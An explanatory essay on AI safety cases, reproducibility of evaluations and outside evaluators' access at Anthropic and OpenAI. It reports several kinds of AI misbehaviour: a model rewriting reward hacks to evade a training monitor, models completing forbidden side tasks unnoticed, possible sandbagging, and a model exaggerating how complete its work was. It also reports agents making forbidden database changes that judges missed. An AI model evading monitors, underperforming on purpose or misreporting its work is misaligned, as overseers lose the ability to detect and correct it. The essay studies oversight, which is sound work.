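No single test or audit is enough for a strong safety claim, so a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs have long had to write them. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments by type. Three of their types cover most current practice:

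- Inability: the model could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- Safeguards: other people or systems would stop it.
- Disposition: the model will not try, or will do so very rarely.

Take a company that wants to use a coding agent for a year on a system that holds customer records. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The company starts by stating its claim: "In up to a million tasks, the March release of agent A will cause fewer than one leak of customer records on average." It then divides the claim into sub-claims. For a leak to happen, the agent has to attempt one, break out of its isolated workspace, and get past a monitor that checks its actions:

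expected leaks = tasks × P(attempt) × P(breaks out, if it attempts) × P(monitor misses it, if it breaks out)

The next step is to collect evidence for each sub-claim and write down what the evidence assumes:

| Argument | Evidence | 95% upper limit | Assumption | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition: it rarely attempts a leak | No attempts in 3,000 realistic tasks | 0.1% | It behaves the same way in tests and in use | It may recognise tests, or act differently in a team |
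| Inability: it cannot break out | Specialists fine-tuned it for the purpose, and it failed all 40 trials | 7% | The specialists drew out its full ability | It may be sandbagging, or a new tool may help it |
| Safeguards: the monitor would stop it | The monitor caught all 300 leaks that testers staged | 1% | Staged leaks are as hard to spot as real ones | The agent may find a disguise that the testers did not |

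At these limits, a million tasks would produce up to 1,000 attempts. About 70 would break out, and the monitor would miss roughly 0.7 of them. Together, three modest pieces of evidence support a claim that would have needed millions of trials to test directly. Each limit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the company can be only about 85 per cent confident that all three hold.

The multiplication is valid only if each figure still holds after the earlier steps have happened. A more skilled agent would probably be better at both breaking out and deceiving the monitor. If the next release broke out half the time and the monitor missed a fifth of those cases, the same 1,000 attempts would produce 100 leaks. The calculation also fails if an agent attempts leaks mainly when the monitor is down. The company should look for single causes that could weaken several sub-claims at once, and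 repeat the tests when it changes the model, the permissions or the monitor.

Anthropic's tests of the system that monitors its training show how much a safeguard's measured performance can depend on the opponent. A key part of the system reliably detected about 90 per cent of a set of realistic reward hacks. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite some of the detected examples to make them less conspicuous. After one attempt at each, the system still flagged all of them as severe. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts at each, with the monitor's reasoning as feedback, about 40 per cent fell below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers this last test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

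An argument from disposition is the hardest to support by testing, since two models can behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, as Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows. But it becomes more important as models improve, because an argument from inability no longer holds once a model gains the ability, and a very capable model may get around safeguards that worked on earlier models.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide

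Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses all three kinds of argument. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic assumes the model could significantly help people who have basic technical training. It therefore relies on safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and security measures against theft of the model's weights.

For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic argues that the model lacks the ability to cross the threshold, which is replacing the few specialists whose expertise such a project would need. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. The testers used an earlier version of the model that did not refuse requests. Its scientific judgement may have been somewhat worse than the released version's,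 which Anthropic says modestly lowers its confidence in the conclusion.

Anthropic's argument about the risk that a model might act against its developer's wishes considers both whether the model would try something harmful and whether it would succeed despite safeguards. Anthropic has set out such arguments as numbered claims since its first Risk Report, in February 2026. One claim in the current version is that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because a lack of observed misconduct is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden it.

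Results from Mythos 5.1 weakened that claim somewhat. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22 per cent of the time without written reasoning and 13.9 per cent with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15 per cent of the time in both conditions, against an older monitor. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was at undermining the oversight it faced. The result without reasoning is evidence against that conclusion, since the model evaded a stronger monitor more often. Anthropic's overall rating of this risk was "low", up from "very low" in earlier reports.

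The card's most explicit threshold concerns automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, which Anthropic judges by whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in its pace. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition. The most important evidence came from staff who had worked with the model and found that it often stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was. Anthropic also cited its internal measures of research speed, many of which it keeps confidential, and the trend in its models' benchmark scores.

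OpenAI has also started from capabilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines levels of dangerous capability and requires tests for them during development and before release. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stricter conditions for training itself. A model in training can run code and use tools, so it may cause harm before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI had recently experienced a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment.

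OpenAI's argument has a similar structure to a safety case, though OpenAI does not call it one. Alignment training is meant to make harmful attempts less likely, monitoring to detect them, and security measures to limit what they can achieve. The monitoring begins with detectors that read the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI does not say how much evidence of alignment would be enough to restart the largest run.

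### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains about how Anthropic reaches its verdicts: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." In the biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision and thinks most such decisions turn out well, but wants to know what score would have changed it. Without an answer, each model can be a little more capable than the last without any being judged to have crossed the threshold. METR similarly considered the February Risk Report's conclusion about automated research inadequately supported.

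Anthropic concedes part of this. The system card for Mythos Preview says the company's capability assessments rely increasingly on subjective judgement, because the model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic said it chose the title "risk report" because it was not claiming to have achieved a level of risk set in advance.

There are good reasons not to let a test score automatically decide whether a model is safe. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, yet staff who use them daily do not think they are close to replacing a senior researcher, so a rule based on those scores would have triggered too early. Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks for which Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable ability, but nobody would claim that the danger begins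 exactly at 0.80. A published pass mark also gives developers a target.

Relying on judgement also has a weakness, because the people judging may change the threshold. The threshold for new weapons was originally whether a model could "significantly help" certain attackers. Anthropic acknowledged in April that, read literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models. It applied a stricter reading, closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said that it would probably revise the policy to match. The stricter reading may well describe the danger better. But Anthropic chose it when its model was already close to the threshold and it wanted to use the model, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the change was a sensible clarification or just a convenient one.

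Fixing a number in advance does not by itself end such disputes. Shortly before Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz disagreed. With a threshold of 2, the central estimate is just below it and the upper end is well above it. The company would also have needed to decide beforehand who measures the speed-up and whether to act on the central estimate or the upper end. The upper end is the more sensible choice when the harm would be severe and irreversible.

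Some existing rules combine the two approaches. Anthropic's CoBench tests whether a model can diagnose real problems from the company's past, and the company's August Risk Report stated that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85 per cent. A lower score counts against the claim that the model can replace them, while a higher one leaves the question to expert judgement. OpenAI's monitoring rule also sets the burden of proof in advance. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work.

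## Getting the same result from other people

A developer's verdict on its own model depends on measurements it made itself. Other people can check those measurements by trying to get the same result in one of three ways. Suppose a company reports that its model answers 62 per cent of 400 tax questions correctly. In a rerun, another team would run the company's test software on the same model and questions. In a rebuild, the team would write its own software from the company's published description. In a new test, it would check the claim that the model is good at tax without using those questions, for example by having accountants mark the model's work on real tax returns.

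| | Errors it can expose | Errors it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Lucky runs, misreported scores, changes in the model or in the software it depends on | Faults in the questions, answer key or scoring program, because the second team copies them |
| Rebuild | Bugs in the original software, and choices that affect the score but are missing from the description | Faults in the questions and answer key, if the second team reuses them |
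| New test | Questions that don't measure the ability, contamination, and shortcuts that work only on the old test | Faults that both tests share, such as the same grader |

METR's time-horizon estimates were inflated by a faulty penalty in the software that fitted its curves. Anyone who reran that software on the same data would have got the same inflated horizons, but someone who rebuilt the program from the formula would probably have left out the penalty and got shorter horizons.

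A new test can find the most serious faults, but if its result disagrees with the original, the reason is harder to identify. If the accountants give the model poor marks, the tax questions may have been too easy, the accountants may have been too strict, or the two tests may measure different skills. This is the experimenter's regress again. When a rerun gives a different result, there are fewer possible causes, and the second team can often find the right one by comparing the two runs answer by answer.

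### Why the same test gives different scores

In 2023 Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 per cent on the multiple-choice exam MMLU when tested with HELM, a harness from Stanford University, and 48.8 per cent with another harness, lm-eval-harness (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, *Every Eval Ever*, 2026). The exam has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error is less than 1 point either way and can't explain the 15-point gap.

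A Hugging Face blog post at the time traced the gap to how each program read the model's answers. HELM checked which letter the model produced, while the other program compared the probabilities of the full text of the four answers. A model may give the letter B the highest probability but still give a higher probability to the full text of answer C than to that of answer B. Both scoring methods are reasonable, and people called both results "MMLU".

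A formula can be ambiguous in the same way. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better:

perplexity = e^(total prediction error / number of units)

Perplexity measures a model's prediction error averaged over units of text, which can be words or tokens. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard collection of Wikipedia text when the evaluator counts tokens and 8.79 when the evaluator counts words, although the total error is the same. A team rebuilding the test from a paper that didn't specify the unit could get either number.

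Even the same software can give different results. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three small open models and compared each answer's score with the one HELM had published. The scores largely agreed on most benchmarks but differed on three.

One benchmark tests whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same item. The published run and the rerun each had 1,000 numbered examples, but they had none in common. HELM chooses the examples at random, using a fixed starting number that should give everyone the same selection. But a newer version of a data-handling library put the listings in a different order, so the same starting number produced a different selection. Batzner and colleagues noticed because they matched examples by their text rather than by number, which would have meant comparing answers to different questions.

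One model scored zero on a reasoning benchmark because all its published answers were blank. The model had written answers, but each began with a line break, and HELM was set to cut off an answer at the first line break. In the rerun, the answers were not blank, and the model scored low but above zero. The results probably differed because the published run used an online service and the rerun used a local copy of the model. Anyone who saw only the published score could have mistaken the formatting problem for a lack of reasoning ability.

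On a test of factual knowledge, the two runs agreed on about 92 per cent of scores for all three models. This benchmark tells the model to choose its words partly at random, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has a chance p of scoring on a question, two runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

With p at 4 per cent, the runs would agree only 92 per cent of the time even if neither had a fault. On a test with no randomness, the same level of agreement would be a reason to look for a fault. Some smaller differences on other benchmarks remain unexplained because the old records lack enough detail about how the models ran.

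### What to publish so that others can rerun a test

These cases suggest most of what a second team needs:

- the exact version of the model, and the online service or local software that ran it
- the questions, with a way to check that their text is the same
- the complete prompts, including any worked examples
- the harness, with version numbers for it and for the libraries it uses
- the settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words), the maximum length of an answer, the number of answers per question and any marker that ends an answer early
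- for agents, the tools they had and the limits on steps, time and money
- the scoring rule, including the name and instructions of any model that acts as a judge
- every answer with its score
- the number of runs, and which of them count towards the reported result
- who ran the test, and their relationship to the developer.

A second team could rerun the test without the last item, but readers need it to judge the result. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar list into 27 questions for the makers of an evaluation, including what the evaluation is for and what could make it unreliable.

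Published test questions can end up in training data. An evaluator who wants to keep the questions private can share them in confidence with a second evaluator and publish everything else.

### How often anyone checks

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) presented a website that shows how well people document and check AI test results. It combines descriptions of benchmarks, basic facts about models, and the results that Batzner and colleagues' project collects. Readers can see whether a result comes with the settings needed to rerun the test, how completely the benchmark's makers have documented the benchmark, who reported the score, and whether other people got a different one. The site covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

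Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the pairs of a model and a benchmark, so most results had no second measurement to confirm them. That party was often someone other than the developer. OpenAI, for example, reported only 27 of the 213 results for its GPT-5. Results that only the developer had reported were most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1 per cent, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8 per cent.

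Reuel and colleagues found only 181 cases in which several organisations had reported comparable scores for the same model on the same benchmark, scored in the same way. In 94 of these (51.9 per cent), the scores differed by more than their 5 per cent threshold. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent across three organisations. Reuel and colleagues also report a much lower rate of disagreement, 7.2 per cent, but this is a share of all the roughly 900 pairs of model and benchmark with scores from more than one organisation, and most of those pairs had no comparable scores.

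The figure of 51.9 per cent may still overstate how often organisations disagree. The threshold ignores sampling error, so on a small benchmark chance alone could produce a difference that exceeds it. The site may also treat different models as the same one. One of its examples is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9 per cent on a harder version of MMLU according to Hugging Face and 61.8 per cent according to Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

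Few of the results came with enough information to rerun the test. Reuel and colleagues looked for the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents, they also looked for a plan of the test and its limits. They found at least one of these missing from 96.5 per cent of results. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders' records included 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records included none.

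Volunteers and automatic programs copy many of these results from papers and leaderboards, so some settings may be public but missing from the database. The share of results without published settings is therefore probably somewhat lower than 96.5 per cent. But a record with both settings may not have enough detail for someone to repeat the test, because it need not include the random seed or the hardware. Reuel and colleagues also warn that a complete record does not guarantee a good test, and that developers might present it as if it did.

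*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), a review from November, found a similar shortage of outside checks in the reports that developers publish with new models. It examined a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, developers had copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports, and in eight they had rerun the rivals under a single set-up.

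Two language models coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A program checked that their quotations were real, but no person checked the coding. The first two models agreed fairly well on these items, scoring 0.73 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also would not show any tests that outsiders may have run on the reported models after the reports came out.

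Copied scores make a result look better confirmed than it is. If three reports give the same score for a rival model, but two of them copied it from the third, only one team has measured it.

### When evaluators share their errors

Separate measurements can also have errors in common. Evaluators who use the same questions, grader or harness will tend to be wrong in the same direction. If n evaluators have errors of similar size, and any two of those errors have a correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of

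n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent evaluators. Five evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more of the same hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. Two evaluators whose errors correlate at only 0.2 are worth about 1.7, more than any number of evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.8. The correlation is rarely known, but a reader can find out what the evaluators had in common.

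Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, shows how misleading agreement can be. Im used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. Four automatic evaluators scored the same 2,160 conversations:

- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final state of the database with the correct one.
- A language model acting as a judge read the conversation and decided whether the agent had done well.
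- The same judge read the conversation together with the company's policy.
- A simple rule checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one.

When the judge assessed a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 per cent of conversations, mostly because it passed conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. Testing the judge only by running it again would have made it look very reliable.

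To find out which evaluators were right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. They identified 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy did not allow it. Such conversations could end politely and show no obvious problem. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy, while the benchmark's scoring and the simple rule flagged all 11. The scoring and the rule both rely on the benchmark's answer key, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than their agreement with the two people, who had not seen the key.

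The first judge was GPT-4.1 mini. The larger GPT-4.1 passed nine of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy and ten with it, so a panel of both models would usually have agreed on the wrong verdict. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol passed six without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the two people considered entirely correct.

The simple rule missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, mostly because it did not check what the change contained. None of the four evaluators judged compliance with the policy better than a rule that always answered "compliant". The two people who labeled the conversations, Im and a colleague, often disagreed about compliance too, so their labels are a weaker standard for it. Eleven forbidden changes are too few to estimate precisely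 how often a judge misses them, but they are enough to show that a judge's verdict can't replace a check of the database.

### The claims about Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Outsiders checked one prominent claim in several ways. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure important software. Anthropic claimed that the model was a leap forward in cybersecurity skills. In June, the research group Epoch AI published a review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separated two skills within this claim. One is finding weaknesses in software, and the other is developing exploits, which are ways to take advantage of those weaknesses.

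The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested the model with tasks of its own. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

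Because AISI designed these tests itself, they could have exposed a fault in Anthropic's tests. The results support a claim of greater overall ability, but they don't measure the two skills separately, since an attack may need both. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model, so AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

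Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests. According to Epoch AI, part of this disagreement arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators had tested an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the best models. When AISI tested the newer version, it completed the network simulation in six of ten attempts, up from three successes, though with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which the earlier one had never done, in three of ten attempts.

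Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development. It estimated that the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This estimate is not fully independent of the other evidence, because it includes AISI's results and one of Anthropic's own benchmarks. However, the model also made large gains on the other benchmarks, so the claim about exploit development holds up well. Anthropic's post *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability a "step-change" and one of the main reasons for the model's limited release.

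The claim about finding weaknesses remained unsettled. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations were probably searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same funding.

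Results from curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, support the same conclusion. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for weaknesses. Mythos Preview found one more, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. This is weak evidence about other software, since the earlier tools may have left little to find. Mozilla, by contrast, rated the model equal to elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which weaknesses were serious.

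In a fairer comparison, evaluators would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same software, budget and amount of help from human reviewers. They would then count the confirmed weaknesses and false alarms from each. The public evidence that Epoch AI reviewed in June included no such comparison.

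## Using outside evaluators

Outsiders could check claims about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability because Anthropic let them run the model. But running a model does not show how it behaved during training, how staff use it before release, or how much it speeds up its developer's research. The evidence on those questions is in the company's records, its unreleased models and what its staff remember, so an evaluator needs access inside the company to examine it.

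Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a model's final version, shortly before release, is no longer enough. A badly behaved model could do damage inside the company long before that, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. The incident involving Hugging Face, for example, arose well before any final version existed.

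### What an outside assessment needs

An evaluator first needs enough expertise to notice a bad argument for a correct conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A less careful reviewer might have endorsed the conclusion and left readers thinking the survey supported it.

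An evaluator's access determines which errors it can find. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a criticism nobody could have made from the public version.

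An evaluator with little time has to rely on the company's own summaries. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because it rests entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. They could judge whether the report's argument followed from its evidence, but not whether that evidence was complete.

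The evaluator also needs to choose the questions. A company that chooses them can focus on areas where it expects to do well, and the resulting report may be accurate in every detail but misleading as a whole.

Freedom to publish matters most when a company uses several evaluators. Suppose that an evaluator would approve a safe system 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 30 per cent of the time. If the company hires one evaluator and cannot block the report, approval is three times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. Now suppose it hires five who work independently, and can veto any report. For an unsafe system, the chance that at least one of them approves is

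1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent

For a safe system it is almost 100 per cent. A reader who sees one favourable report and does not know about the others has learned very little.

Finally, evaluators should be independent of the company they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that they should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult because a company that supplies access can withdraw it. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's own future access.

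### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's largest assessment of this kind examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

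*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data, which also lists benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so its conclusions depend on the accuracy of Anthropic's records.

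Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR added that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz calls this range a confidence interval, but METR based it on judgement rather than calculating it from a sample.

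The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

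An index based on models from all developers gave only 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later rise look steeper.

A faster pace does not have to come from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, then AI alone would have raised it to

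1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times the old rate

The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 2.6 if it is 3 times. The first result is below, and the second above, the doubling that Anthropic treats as a threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had passed the mark for "dramatic acceleration".

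Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may produce nothing useful.

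### What readers can conclude from redacted evidence

METR states at the start of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and some important intermediate measures.

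METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

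Companies show their most sensitive records only to people who agree to keep them secret, so deeper access usually leaves the evaluator with more evidence that it cannot publish. By contrast, Anthropic made no redactions to the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it. Those reviewers had seen one internal document, whereas the November team had seen the company's training data and forecasts.

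The published index scores are direct evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on benchmarks, although the size of the change depends on the analysis. METR's overall figure of about two deserves less confidence because it also rests on evidence that readers cannot see. It still deserves considerable weight, since METR has relevant expertise, took no payment and disclosed the weaknesses in its position. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed.

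However, a reader cannot tell whether another competent team would have reached the same figure. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow future progress, so readers have even less information about those. They can reasonably believe that METR saw relevant evidence and judged it honestly, but they cannot check its judgement.

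In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. This agreement adds little confirmation because METR got its data from Anthropic, and any error in the company's records would affect both organisations' conclusions.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, had asked for the unredacted report. White refused, saying the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that good reasons for not publishing the information don't justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

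Byrne's proposal would ease the trade-off by letting a second group examine the evidence without Anthropic's competitors seeing it, though the risk of leaks would be somewhat higher. The committee would need technical advisers to make much use of the report.

Evaluators can also tell readers whether the redactions seem justified. When Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. In November, according to Brinsa, METR reported Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them.

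In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay from before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs a clear claim and a settled method of checking it. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgements that outsiders can't inspect. This is a stronger objection to redaction than a lack of trust in METR, because even honest evaluators need critics who can find faults in their methods.

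### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) sets out the terms from the announcement in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models.

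Those categories are much narrower than Anthropic's right to redact anything non-public from the November assessment, which had begun in August. But even redactions limited to them could remove a great deal, because the details that matter most to competitors may also be the best evidence about the pace of research.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research describes its agreement with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms from Apollo and OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

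| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
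| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, whose colleagues may talk freely to METR | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, plus pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request cuts of intellectual property and other non-public information |
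| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the alignment of models in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run, including looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Goodfire's researchers will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and correct its training. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. That is fair, but the work may still make the models safer.

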